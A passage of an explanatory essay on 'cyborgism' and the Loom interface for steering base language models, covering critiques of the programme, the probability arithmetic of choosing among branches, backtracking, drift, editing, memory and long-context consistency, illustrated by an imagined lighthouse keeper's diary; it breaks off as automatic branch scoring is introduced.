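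Janus replied that several people had called the essay one of the most profound things they had ever read, and that nonsense could not have this effect on several intelligent people. The critic pointed to the long history of intelligent people believing crazy things. The critic is right on this point, because strong reactions show only that a text affects its readers, and inkblots can do that too.

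Janus's better defence came in an exchange with an admirer, who had concluded that a human was behind most of the art in the essay because a person had chosen which passages to continue. Janus agreed, saying that most of the ideas were Janus's own, or too similar to be an accident, although Janus had never told the model about them. Another commenter noted that curating is close to the pruning in "babble and prune", an account of creativity in which people produce many ideas freely and then discard most of them. The critic returned three years later, still unconvinced, and said that pruning works only if there is something in the babble to find, and that there was nothing in this case.

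Janus kept passages that expressed or suggested an interesting concept, which a fake Feynman quotation can easily do. Nobody separately checked the quotations before publication. The critic instead wanted claims that a reader could rely on, and the essay fails by that standard.

The essay may still have helped its curator think. Janus credits it with a comparison between the random draws that shape a model's text and the random events that shape the physical universe. Janus later found the same idea about physics in a book by Seth Lloyd. But if most of the ideas were the curator's, the essay is weak evidence of what code-davinci-002 could have written alone.

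### Whether the person alone is steering

*Cyborgism* describes the person as the only one steering. One commenter wrote that the most fundamental objection is that nobody knows how to tell whether people who become part of a cyborg stay in control of it. A defender replied that the whole point was to build systems in which people do stay in control, so finding a way to tell was essential. Another commenter was enthusiastic about the proposal but thought it false to say without qualification that the human does the steering, because some of the steering happens inside the model's contribution.

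In the keeper's diary, for example, the curator picked the branch with the tender to give the keeper some company, but the model had introduced the tender. A curator who sees five branches chooses which one to continue, but has much less control over which five appear.

Janus reports that during a fight scene in AI Dungeon, a character broke off to explain how reality was woven on a "Loom of Time". Janus branched the story and nudged another character to ask about it, and one of the resulting branches contained an operating manual for the device that described its interface. Janus had not chosen the story's premise or expected a manual, and could control only so many features at once, but took the episode as proof that selection could steer a text anywhere without the curator writing a word. If the account is accurate, part of the design of Loom, cyborgism's main tool, came from text a model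 generated and Janus recognised as useful.

Kees and Janus could reply that a base model has no goal of its own to steer towards. It predicts the next token as well as it can, and does not make a worse prediction now to bring about a particular ending later. That is a fair answer to the fear of a hidden plan, but the training text can still push a story towards horror without anybody wanting it. A curator who is tired or finds the ghost story entertaining may let this happen.

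Another commenter suspected that trouble would look more like a new goal that neither the person nor the model had at the start than like a struggle for control. The commenter still thought cyborgs would in many ways be easier to keep safe than independent AI, because the change is gradual and people have long lived with technology that influences how they think. The post lists a formal account of human agency as future work, and warns that without one, researchers might build systems in which the human is not really in charge.

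### The limit set by human speed

Several commenters raised Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a job can become when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a researcher can hand a fraction p of the work to a model that does it instantly, and must do the rest at the old pace. The greatest possible speed-up, S, is then

S = 1 / (1 − p)

Handing over half the work can at most double a researcher's speed, and handing over 90% can at most multiply it by ten. One critic expected cyborgism to raise the rate of research by less than 50%, which by the same calculation amounts to saying that researchers could hand over less than a third of their work.

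Loom users still have to read the completions, and a faster model would not shorten that reading. If one paragraph needs 100 completions of 75 words each, reading them all takes half an hour at 250 words a minute, though a curator who stops at the first good one will usually finish sooner.

The critic concluded that autonomous agents would outcompete cyborgs. Another commenter agreed that they eventually would, but thought it was still unclear how far human-steered AI could go first, and saw that as a reason to build better tools for it. One commenter pointed out that the same human bottleneck also limits how much damage a cyborg with bad goals could do.

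The post answers that faster versions of existing work "will only buy us so much", and that the real hope lies in kinds of thinking nobody could do before. Amdahl's law does not rule this out, because it compares two ways of doing the same job. But the argument depends on finding examples of such work. Janus offers the running joke and some unpublished ideas, which outsiders cannot assess.

### The risks of immersion

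A commenter called Flipnash, who had done similar work and tracked branches with Git, described losing the barrier between personal thoughts and generated text, much as a video game player stops noticing the controller. This left Flipnash open to being hurt by what the characters said, and they could say anything the model gave a nonzero probability. Models also tend to continue gloomy text in the same mood. Flipnash advised other users to steer towards solutions, leave despairing branches, and get enough sleep.

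Janus experienced the same loss of a barrier and designed interfaces to encourage it, believing that a good interface should be invisible. But seeing several completions side by side turned out to offer some protection, because a cruel remark from the keeper's ghost has less force when he talks about the weather in four other branches. Passages that seemed true still affected Janus, who considered cyborgism suitable only for psychologically healthy and resilient people.

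Another commenter thought it dangerous to talk to a language model for hours at a time. One reply was that base models are trained only to predict text, so they get no practice in influencing readers. The writer of this reply acknowledged that the danger might return if models were trained on feedback from their users, which *Cyborgism* also proposes. Janus added that people are more likely to become attached to a stable character in a chat window than to the shifting characters of a base model. This seems plausible, but it suggests that using Loom to keep one character steady over hundreds of pages could make attachment more likely.

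One commenter warned that a simulator can be addictive for somebody who wants to escape the real world. Janus expected few alignment researchers to give in to this, partly because the experience is disturbing and keeps reminding them why their work matters. But one AI Dungeon player reported feeling more like themselves when their thoughts were intertwined with the program's. These are all personal accounts, and people who were badly harmed may be less likely to write one.

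### What became of the programme

In November 2023, the *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* listed cyborgism as an active programme and guessed, with a question mark, that it had six full-time staff. The only output it listed was the original post proposing the programme. A year later, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gave no staff estimate and listed one output, Pantheon Interface, a tool from July 2024. Neither review identified a funder. Both listed the programme's critic as "self", presumably because the original post had criticised its own plan so thoroughly.

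Such surveys can miss things. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says that its compilers are non-specialists in almost every area it covers and spent about two hours on each entry. It still links to the 2023 post.

The programme also lost some of its early support, or never fully had it. Connor Leahy, who coined the word "cyborgism", worked at Conjecture. The company's staff had helped develop the ideas, and it hosted its own version of Loom, called Bonsai. By late 2023, the survey listed him and Conjecture under a different programme, which aimed to build AI that partly emulates human reasoning.

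One person who tried Loom after reading the proposal found it fun but sometimes frustrating, and learned that the open-source version was old and hard to use, while newer versions were proprietary or not open to the public. Kees and Janus had recommended keeping such tools from spreading too easily, for safety reasons. This would also have left fewer people able to test whether the method worked.

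Most of the posts that link to the proposal date from 2023, including several follow-ups about working as a cyborg. Links from 2026 come from posts mainly about other subjects, such as AI tools for human reasoning and, that April, the inner experience of digital minds. The tools have lasted better, as Loom's later descendants show. The outputs in the 2023 and 2024 surveys include no comparison of alignment researchers who work this way with those who don't, so the evidence that it speeds up their research is still largely anecdotal.

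## How choosing among continuations keeps a character on course

Both Janus and the testers who worked with Reynolds and McDonell found that choosing among branches gave them a good deal of control over long texts. Simple arithmetic shows how choosing can have such a large effect and where it stops working.

### The arithmetic of repeated rejection

Let p be the acceptance probability, the chance that one freshly sampled segment meets the curator's standard. For the lighthouse keeper, the standard might be that an entry is terse, fits 1890 and comes from the keeper himself. Suppose that p is the same for every segment and that one segment has no effect on the next. An uncurated diary then stays acceptable for k segments with probability

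p^k

A curator who samples N branches at each step fails only when all N are bad, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of finding at least one acceptable branch at every one of k steps is therefore

[1 − (1 − p)^N]^k

For a diary of 50 segments, the two formulas give these chances:

| Acceptance probability | No curation | 5 samples per step | 20 samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
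| p = 0.8 | 0.000014 | 0.98 | almost 1 |
| p = 0.3 | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.0001 | 0.96 |

If p = 0.8, four segments in five are good, but only about one uncurated 50-segment diary in 70,000 would be good throughout. Taking five samples per step raises the chance to 98%. If p = 0.3, five samples are almost never enough, and the curator needs 20 per step for a 95% chance of success. A 500-segment diary needs only 26 per step for the same chance.

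Sinha and colleagues use the same assumptions to work out how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success, s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When p, the chance of success at each step, is already high, the small improvement that curation makes to it adds a great deal of length. At p = 0.8, an uncurated diary has an even chance of lasting about three segments. With five samples to choose from at each step, p rises to 0.99968, and the diary has an even chance of lasting about 2,170 segments.

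Janus samples until a completion is good enough, which takes 1/p samples per segment on average. The whole diary therefore takes about 63 samples at p = 0.8 and 167 at p = 0.3. A curator who could judge only complete diaries would have to generate about 70,000 at p = 0.8 to get one that passed.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove a more extreme version of this result. Their generator writes a string of D symbols, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Rejecting complete strings takes D × 2^D calls to the generator on average, while rejecting one symbol at a time takes 2D. For 50 symbols, that is about 56 quadrillion calls compared with 100. The proof assumes a judge who always knows whether an unfinished string can still become acceptable, and no human curator has that ability.

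Real stories also have easy and hard moments. Suppose that 49 of the keeper's entries have p = 0.9, but on the night of the shipwreck almost every branch turns melodramatic, and p drops to 0.02. The average is still 0.88, which would suggest a success rate above 99% with five samples per step. The true rate is just under 10%, because all five samples will usually fail on the night of the shipwreck. A 95% chance of an acceptable entry for that night would require about 150 samples. Hard moments like this may be why Janus sometimes needed 100 or more completions.

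### How the kept segment affects the next one

The calculation so far treats every step as a fresh roll of the same dice. But the segment that the curator keeps becomes part of the text the model reads, so it can change the next acceptance probability. With a separate p_i for each step, the chance of getting through the diary along a given path is

Π_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

where each p_i depends on everything the curator has kept so far.

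The earlier picture of a model weighing several kinds of document shows how this can help. After the opening entries, 95% of the weight was on a genuine diary and 5% on a ghost story. Suppose that a genuine diary produces an acceptable next entry 80% of the time, and a ghost story 10% of the time. Then

p = 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765

An acceptable entry is eight times as likely in a genuine diary as in a ghost story, so keeping one reduces the weight on the ghost story from 5% to 0.7% and raises p to 0.795. The gain is larger when the text has started to drift toward the ghost story. If the ghost story has 51% of the weight, one acceptable entry reduces that to 12% and raises p from 0.44 to 0.72. Nothing in the text shows that the entry was the best of five, so it counts as ordinary evidence that the diary is genuine.

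The running-sum experiment, in which past errors led to more errors, gives some support for this. When Sinha and colleagues gave very large models an entirely correct history, the models were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, even without reasoning before they answered. A curator who rejects bad segments also gives the model a cleaner history. However, the researchers could supply the right answer at any point, while a curator has to wait for the model to produce one.

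A character can also become steadier without a curator. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated speakers in civic deliberations and measured how accurately each turn could be matched to the right speaker. In models with extra training for the task, later turns were often easier to match than earlier ones. The paper attributes this to the growing transcript, which looked more and more like the training material and gave the model more context. A base model has no such training on the keeper, but a long run of good entries might have a similar effect.

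The feedback can also work against the curator, who may accept a slightly chatty entry that makes a very chatty one more likely. Suppose that p starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.3 after ten segments. With five samples per step, the chance of completing the 50-segment diary is then 0.0006, but a curator who assumed that p would stay at 0.8 would estimate 0.98. If p instead starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.7 after ten segments, the chance is 0.14, compared with 0.0001 if p had stayed at 0.3. A curator who measures p only at the start can therefore misjudge the chance of completing the diary by a factor of a thousand or more in either direction.

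### When the livelier branch leads to drift

Because of this feedback, the best segment to read now may not be the best one to continue from. Suppose the curator has two acceptable branches for the next entry:

```
 ├─ A  16 March. Wind W, light. Cleaned the glass. No sail.
 └─ B  16 March. Wind W, light. A light on the reef at two. No man could stand there.
```

B is terse, fits the period and sounds like the keeper. It is also much more interesting, so most people would choose it. But if it points to a ghost story as strongly as the earlier line about the knocking did, choosing it raises the weight on the ghost story to 51%, and p falls from 0.77 to 0.44. The curator probably won't notice, because a batch of five still contains an acceptable entry about 95% of the time. If the next choice is equally lively ("The light again, nearer"), the weight on the ghost story rises to 95% and p falls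 to 0.13. Two choices that each met the standard have then changed the genre, and about half of all batches contain no acceptable entry.

A curator who wants the diary to last should therefore compare branches by their prospects as well as their prose. For a branch x, the relevant quantity is

V(x) = P(the remaining segments can meet the standard | the text so far, then x)

People can only guess at V(x) from their knowledge of genres and of the model, though some algorithms try to estimate it. Always choosing the plainest branch doesn't solve the problem, because dull entries also make more dull entries likely. After three entries that all read "No sail", a fourth is very likely, and the diary may get stuck in a loop. The curator could keep B but look for a next entry that explains the light, such as a fishing boat caught on the reef at low water. This keeps the excitement and makes the ghost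 story less likely.

Choosing entry by entry changes the kind of diary that results, even if the curator judges unfinished texts perfectly, as Botta and colleagues show with strings of zeros and ones. For example, a diary might have three entries, each with a 50% chance of mentioning the tender, and a curator who requires at least one mention. Seven patterns are acceptable. If the curator generated complete diaries and discarded only those with no mention, each pattern would appear one time in seven, or about 14% of the time. A curator working entry by entry has no reason to reject either of the first two entries, since the third can still mention the tender. The pattern in which only the last entry mentions it therefore appears 25% of the time, and each of the others 12.5%. Step-by-step curation produces more diaries that meet the requirement only at the end than discarding complete diaries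 would.

### Going back to an earlier node

No curator judges every segment correctly. Suppose a curator lets through 5% of the bad segments and keeps sampling until one passes. At p = 0.8, about 1% of the kept segments will be bad, or fewer than one on average in a 50-segment diary. At p = 0.3, about 10% will be bad, or five in the diary, because the curator sees many more bad segments. Each bad segment that is kept may also make the next one worse. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a program does the judging, even small errors can grow into complete failures as the text gets longer. It also proves that a method that sometimes returns to an earlier point copes better with such errors.

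This is called backtracking, and in Loom the curator has to go back far enough to remove the text that caused the problem. If every new branch after the two lively entries about the light is a ghost story, deleting those branches and sampling again from the same node leaves p at 0.13. The curator needs to return to the node before the first light appeared, where p was 0.77.

In the same idealised model, a curator who continues from the second lively entry would need about 13 samples on average to get three more acceptable entries, by which time p would be close to normal again. Going back to before the light and writing five new entries, which gives a diary of the same length, would take about six. The first option takes more samples but keeps the two lively entries, which the curator may think are worth it. In a real text, the curator doesn't know these probabilities, but several bad batches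 in a row are a reasonable sign that the cause is earlier in the text.

Botta and colleagues tested how far back to go, using a small model they had trained to write balanced brackets, such as "[()]". They collected unfinished strings at which the model was about to make a mistake, erased some of the last symbols and let it continue. Without erasing, it completed 33% of the strings correctly. Erasing one symbol raised this to only 37%, erasing four to 59% and erasing eight to 79%. The mistakes seemed to come from unusual combinations of brackets earlier in the string, so removing only the last symbol left most of the problem in place.

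The result for erasing eight symbols may be inflated. Complete strings had 32 symbols, and the researchers supplied at least the first 25 as a prompt, so erasing eight always removed part of the prompt. Some of the improvement therefore came from replacing an awkward opening with one that was easier for the model. In the keeper's diary, this would be like erasing part of the opening entries that a person wrote.

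The same researchers then trained a simple program to decide when to go back. It could do so up to four times, erasing six symbols each time, and accuracy on the difficult strings reached 92%. On 10,000 new prompts, where the model already did well, a version that erased four symbols at a time reduced errors from 240 to about 179. The benefit was also modest on a more realistic task, in which a code-writing model wrote tests for a short function. The share of requested tests that were correct and distinct rose from 66% to 71%, while going back at random left it at 66%. None of these tasks involved fiction, where it is often much harder to tell when the text went wrong.

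### What choosing cannot fix

A curator can choose only from what the model writes. If one 75-word segment in 1,000 is acceptable, finding one takes about five hours of reading on average. A curator can sometimes reach a rare style gradually, because keeping a slightly old-fashioned entry may raise the chance of a more old-fashioned one. This fails if the model never writes a slightly old-fashioned entry.

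Asking for several features at once has a similar effect, which explains the limit that Janus noticed in *Cyborgism*. If the keeper's next entry must have ten independent features, each with a 50% chance of appearing, only one sample in 1,024 will have them all. If the curator instead requires one feature in each of ten entries, getting all ten takes about 20 samples in total. Each feature counts as one bit of selection. The curator can therefore have a west wind, a late tender and a broken barometer, but should usually introduce them one at a time.

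Slow drift is harder to deal with because the curator may never see a bad segment. Suppose each of the keeper's entries is 3% longer than the one before. His first entry has 94 characters and the next has about 97, and nobody would notice the difference. After 50 steps, he is writing over 400 characters a day and is no longer terse. A curator who compares each branch only with the previous entry would accept every step.

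A better test compares the present text with the beginning. *SPASM* (2026), on simulated conversations between characters, does this by asking a character the same questions before the conversation and at later turns. A program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the drift at turn t as

Drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(A_t))

where A₀ is the original answer, A_t is the later one and E gives the embedding. The result is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it increases as they move apart.

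A curator using Loom could try something similar without disturbing the main story. Every ten entries, the curator could start a side branch in which a visiting inspector asks the keeper why he took the post, then compare his answer with his first one. Embeddings may miss a change of voice if the meaning stays the same, so the curator should also reread the opening entries.

A curator may need to make such checks fairly often. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. Those characters were conversing without a curator, so a diary may drift at a different speed.

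### How much base and chat models leave to choose from

Choosing also helps less when the samples are alike. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. Halving the spread halves both gains. In the extreme case, every sample begins with the same cheerful greeting and they all pass or fail together, so generating 100 is no better than generating one.

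One measure of this variety is the branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's actual predictions. It is

B = exp(H / n)

where H is the entropy of the model's whole output and n is its length in tokens. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4. When the keeper's next word is "lamp" at 70%, "glass" at 28% or "radio" at 2%, the branching factor at that point is 1.98. There are three possible words, but the odds are so uneven that they offer about as much choice as two equally likely ones.

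Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories based on 11 human-written plots, and continuations of random text. They drew 50 samples per prompt at temperature 1. They chose each token from only the most likely tokens that together had 90% of the probability, so a word like "radio" in the keeper's example could never appear.

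The base models usually had two to five times the branching factor of the chat models. The difference was greatest at the start of the output, where the branching factor could be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for a chat model. In a separate set of models, the branching factor for stories was 4.05 before chat training. It fell to 2.35 after training on example answers and to 2.17 after further training on people's preferences. If these averages held for a 20-token diary entry, the base model would have over 50,000 times as many effective continuations as the model trained only on example answers. This supports Janus's preference for base models in Loom.

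The difference in meaningful choice is probably much smaller than that ratio suggests, because the branching factor also counts choices that don't affect the story, such as "barque" or "schooner". Yang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the branching factor and a common measure of word variety in a set of samples. The gap between base and chat models also depends on the task and the settings. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and 1.28 for its chat version. A curator who lowers the temperature to make the keeper more consistent will probably also get more similar branches.

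In both base and chat models, the branching factor usually fell as the text grew longer. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued from its own text. This suggests that the keeper's branches may become more alike as his diary goes on, and that an unexpected event could temporarily make them more varied.

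That seems to conflict with Cao, Valiant and Liang's finding that entropy rises as base models continue a story. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens, which Cao and colleagues blame for derailing the text. A curator who allows every token might therefore see more variety over time, but some of it would be nonsense.

A few words can also narrow the range of continuations. When a small chat model supplied single words, mostly near the start, at points where a large base model was uncertain, the base model's branching factor fell quickly, especially on ordinary user requests. If the curator chooses an entry that sounds like a helpful assistant, the next branches may be less varied and less like the keeper.

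Yang and colleagues recommend branching early because accuracy on exam questions dropped when they made a reasoning model start a new continuation from the 25th or 200th token of an earlier answer. This result is puzzling because the original ending was itself a random continuation of the same opening, so a new one drawn with the same settings should be just as accurate on average. The drop may have come from how the researchers selected the openings or drew the samples, so the result gives Loom users little reason to avoid branching late in a diary.

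## Editing the text and restoring what the model has forgotten

Sometimes none of the branches is suitable, and finding one that is could take hours of reading. The curator can then edit the text directly. Editing also helps when a fact that the story depends on has dropped out of the prompt and so no longer constrains what the model writes.

### Four kinds of edit

The mildest edit is to cut a segment short. Suppose the model writes "Wind W, light. Cleaned the glass. Went in to telephone the harbour." The curator can delete the last sentence and sample again from "glass." Every remaining word came from the model, but the deletion is still an intervention.

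The cut has to come early enough, since stopping after "Went in to" would still leave the keeper on his way to the telephone. A stray space at the end can also spoil the next samples, because models usually treat a word and the space before it as one unit. If a curator always trims the ends of entries, the model copies their shorter length.

The second kind of edit replaces a word, such as "Radioed" with "Signalled". This removes the clue that the diary is modern, but the model wrote the rest of the segment to follow the old word. If the next sentence is "They answered at once and promised oil by Friday", the text now implies that the keeper had this exchange by signal lamp. It is safer to delete everything after the new word and let the model continue from there.

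Leaving the wrong word in can be much worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a blog post about Janus's experiments, describes a Victorian story in which GPT-3 has a character take out a cell phone. The model then has to continue a Victorian story that contains modern technology. A dream or a simulation would explain the mixture, so the characters start to discuss the inconsistencies in their world. Loops can end in a similar way. After repeating a sentence many times, GPT-3 sometimes added that this was an example of text from a language model, because its training data included discussions of GPT-2 repeating itself. If the keeper writes "Oil low" four days running, the curator should delete the repetitions before sampling again.

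Writing half a sentence gives the curator more control. "Found the boat" sets the subject of the next entry, and the model fills in where the boat was and who was in it. But nothing in the prompt separates the curator's words from the keeper's. If the curator types "Really worried about the oil", it becomes another example of the keeper's writing, and later entries may copy its modern tone. Typing only a few words, as *Cyborgism* describes Janus doing, limits this risk because a fragment like "The tender" has hardly any style to copy.

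The last option is to rewrite an earlier passage. A curator who wants the shipwreck to seem less sudden could go back to the April entry and add "Reef buoy adrift." The model can then build on the buoy in whatever it writes next, as long as that entry is still in the prompt. If it isn't, the change affects only human readers.

The model wrote the entries between April and the present without the detail about the buoy, so one of them might mention the buoy in its usual place. The curator can check them all by hand, or return to April and generate them again, which loses whatever was good in them. Loom makes this less risky because one of the commands in socketteer's published list saves an edited node as a new sibling, leaving the original wording in the tree.

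### Bringing old facts back into the prompt

A story longer than the context window needs a way to keep earlier events available to the model. According to the blog post quoted in *Multiverse Writing*, AI Dungeon already had three: pinned memory, automatic summaries, and World Info, a set of entries that the game inserts when their keywords come up. Mitchell describes players shaping a story partly by choosing what went into this memory.

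A pinned note is a piece of text that the program adds to every prompt. It is easy to use and reliable, but a base model isn't trained to follow notes and treats them as part of the document. "CHARACTER: Tom (deceased)" at the top of a lighthouse diary suggests a novelist's working file or a museum catalogue, and the model may continue the text as one of those. An inscription on the diary's first page, in the keeper's own words, could state the same fact without changing the genre.

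A summary can cover two months of entries in a paragraph, but it drops details that might matter later and replaces the keeper's voice with the summarizer's. A curator can keep more of that voice by having the keeper write the summary himself, perhaps as a letter to his sister.

Retrieval keeps the original wording by storing old passages and returning them to the prompt when they become relevant. Reynolds and McDonell were building a system of this kind, which saved and indexed story information automatically. Any such system can search too early. If the prompt ends with "11 July. Wind SW." and the model then brings up the keeper's brother, the program had no cue to search for him before sampling. It would have to search again using the new branches, then resample any that conflict with the retrieved passages.

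In the more recent *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), the prompt for each chapter contains a structured set of notes instead of the previous chapters. For one story of 110,700 words, written with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the final notes ran to about 18,500 words and held 17 character descriptions, 153 past events and 6 unresolved requirements. Each entry has its own label, so updating one leaves the others unchanged. If the notes wrongly listed a dead character as alive, somebody could find and correct the mistake in one place. Notes alone would be a poor substitute for the keeper's old diary entries, though, because they preserve what happened but lose how he wrote about it.

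The curator can also put a reminder inside the story by having a character mention the fact. The best measurements of reminders come from chat models. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had models play customers who were shopping or changing flights, and restated the customer's goal at the fourth and seventh turns. At each turn they measured how far the model's predictions had moved from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. They describe this divergence, D, with the formula

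D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

where g is the model's systematic tendency to move closer to or further from the reference, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g pulls the model back when D is large, drift levels off instead of growing without limit. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the estimated level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

The formula also implies that a single reminder wears off, since D returns to its old level once δ is back to zero. Drift did resume in some runs. A keeper who mentions his brother's death once may therefore need to mention it again. These conversations were only about ten turns long, so they can't show whether drift would also level off over hundreds of diary entries.

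### The claim that long stories are easy to keep consistent

Reynolds and McDonell thought that writers needed little of this machinery. Curation had made long-range coherence "surprisingly easy to maintain" for their testers, they explained, because a prompt that no longer includes earlier events is usually still compatible with them, as well as with alternatives. If the prompt no longer shows whether the brother is dead, some branches will treat him as dead and others as alive, and the curator can pick one that fits. For references to something more specific, a small suggestion from the writer or a memory system was often enough.

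This is plausible for broad facts with only a few possible values, but less so for the name of the brother's boat, which the model would have to guess.

The evidence was the experience of five beta testers. The paper doesn't report how many contradictions their stories contained, how often they had to make suggestions, or how that changed as the stories grew. The testers were also judging texts they had curated themselves, and readers often miss contradictions. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted 1,000 inconsistencies in 200 stories and asked two professional web novelists to find them. The novelists found 17.1%, while an automated checker found 55%. They read all 200 stories within two days, at a dollar a story, so a careful writer would probably do better. Still, a story can easily seem consistent to its curator and contain many errors.

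### The keeper's dead brother

Suppose the keeper has a brother, Tom, who dies early in the diary. Three entries matter here:

> 2 May 1890. Tom drowned off the reef at the ebb. Boat lost.
>
> 10 June. Tom's coat still on the hook.
>
> 11 July. Wind SW. Tom rowed out with the mail.

With Loom's limit of 6,000 characters, the prompt holds about sixty entries. When the model writes the entry for 11 July, the oldest one it can read is from 12 May. The prompt no longer includes Tom's death, but it still mentions his coat on a hook, which suggests that he will come back for it.

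The simplest response is to reject the branch and take another. Suppose one new entry in five has Tom alive, and this continues for the thirty entries until the coat also leaves the prompt. The curator has to read only seven or eight extra entries, but if they overlook one living Tom in ten, the chance that at least one gets into the diary is about 52%. Resampling also tends to remove Tom from the story altogether, because the easiest branches to accept are those that don't mention him, and the keeper then seems to have forgotten his brother.

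A one-line reminder fixes that. The curator starts the entry for 11 July with "Ten weeks since Tom drowned." and lets the model finish it. Those five words stay in the prompt for about two months and make the model much less likely to write Tom as alive. They also change the story, because the keeper now counts the weeks. The model may write "Eleven weeks since Tom drowned" on 18 July and keep counting into the autumn. A run of entries about a drowned man also looks more like the opening of a ghost story, so the curator may have to reject some branches with knocking at the gallery door.

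The third option is a pinned note, written as an inscription: "Thomas, my brother, drowned 2 May 1890." It takes up less than 1% of the prompt, and readers of the finished diary don't have to see it. But it can be wrong elsewhere in the tree. If the curator goes back to April to try a different branch, the note describes a death that hasn't happened yet, and in some branches Tom may never drown. Loom allows for this because its hidden memory can differ from node to node, but the curator has to keep that memory up to date. A fact that appears in every prompt may also come up in the diary more often than it should.

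| | Effort | How long it lasts | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Seven or eight extra entries to read | One entry at a time | Tom fades from the diary |
| One-line reminder | Five words | About two months | More grief, and possibly ghosts |
| Pinned note | One line, plus upkeep across branches | Until the curator removes it | Less room for the diary, and too many mentions of Tom |

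If Tom was a minor character, resampling is enough. The reminder works best if the keeper's grief belongs in the story, and it can be repeated when it drops out of the prompt. The pinned note is worthwhile when the diary will cover several years and the death must remain true throughout.

### What longer context windows have changed

The million-token window of DeepSeek's base models would hold roughly ninety years of the diary at about 30 tokens a day. But the tool has to send all that text, so a Loom user who keeps the 6,000-character limit gains nothing from a larger window.

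Chat models can now write fairly long stories with few contradictions. Li and colleagues asked a range of them for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and ran the automated checker on the results. The checker found about one error in every eleven stories by GPT-5 with reasoning, and about one in every three by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Errors still increased roughly in line with length. If that continued, a 100,000-word novel would contain about one detected error if GPT-5 wrote it and five if Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and the checker misses many errors. The study didn't include base models. It found that entropy in two smaller Qwen models was 12% and 19% higher in the passages with errors than in the stories as a whole, so high entropy may be a warning sign.

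Why would a model contradict a fact that it can still read? Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, puts most of the blame on other statements that compete with the right one. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. The share that goes to the relevant evidence is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ_j e^(s_j))

where s* is the evidence's score for relevance and the s_j are the scores of everything else. Suppose that a thousand weather entries each score 10 points below the entry about Tom's death. Together they reduce its share only to 96%. One entry about a living Tom with the same score as the death reduces it to 50%, and twelve such entries reduce it to 8%.

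Liu tested this by hiding a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asking for the code. One small model still answered correctly at least 96% of the time with 32,000 tokens of neutral text. In shorter texts, five models scored between 97% and 100% when nothing contradicted the statement, and between 25% and 52% when at least one other statement gave the river a different code. For the only base model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the surrounding text typically cut the probability of the right code by a factor of about 1.4 without a conflicting statement and about 26 with one. The models were small and the task was artificial. Liu also did not manipulate attention directly, so the results don't prove that attention caused the errors.

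Length may still matter when a model has to reason about what it has found. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, extended exam questions to 30,000 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model could recite the necessary information word for word in 97% of cases, yet its accuracy on the questions fell by 24.2%. Performance also fell when the researchers hid the extra text from the model's attention. Liu objects that hiding text leaves gaps unlike any that models encounter in training. In the secret-code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving them visible did not lower it. This is a good reason to distrust the hidden-text experiment, but Liu also found that long stretches of blank space hurt performance on exam questions. Du and colleagues' remedy was similar to a reminder.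 They had GPT-4o repeat the relevant facts just before answering, which improved its scores by up to 4%.

Wang and Sun (2025) studied changed facts like Tom's more directly in *Unable to Forget*. They gave models a stream of updates to 46 items and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates grew, mostly because the models gave old values. Larger models resisted this better, but the size of the context window made no significant difference. Telling the models to disregard the old values barely helped, so a note that says "ignore earlier entries about Tom" probably isn't worth including. Tom's death is a single update, compared with hundreds in the hardest tests, so a large model should usually cope with it.

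A longer window also keeps the curator's mistakes in the prompt for longer. If the entry in which Tom rows out with the mail gets into the diary, it will drop out of a 6,000-character prompt by the middle of September. A million-token prompt will contain both that entry and the conflicting record of his death until somebody deletes the entry.

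## Letting a program choose the branches

A program can read the branches and choose among them in place of the curator. It needs a scorer, usually a second language model, which takes the text so far and a new branch and returns a number rating the branch's quality.

The developer John David Pressman, writing as JD-P in *MiniHF*, expects tools like Loom to move towards automatic selection, because choosing by hand is so much work that users will want to train a scorer on their own judgement. MiniHF is his toolkit for running and training base models such as GPT-J and NeoX. Its early scorers learned from users' ratings and needed many ratings to be useful. A later version prompts a model trained to follow instructions with a yes-or-no question about each branch. The example question in the documentation is whether the text is becoming a wedding party. For the lighthouse keeper, the question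 might be whether the entry is terse, fits 1890 and comes from the keeper. The program then reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. If "yes" has 60% and "no" has 20%, the score could be 60 / (60 + 20) = 0.75.

### Keeping one branch or several

Suppose the base model writes four branches for the next entry, with these scores:
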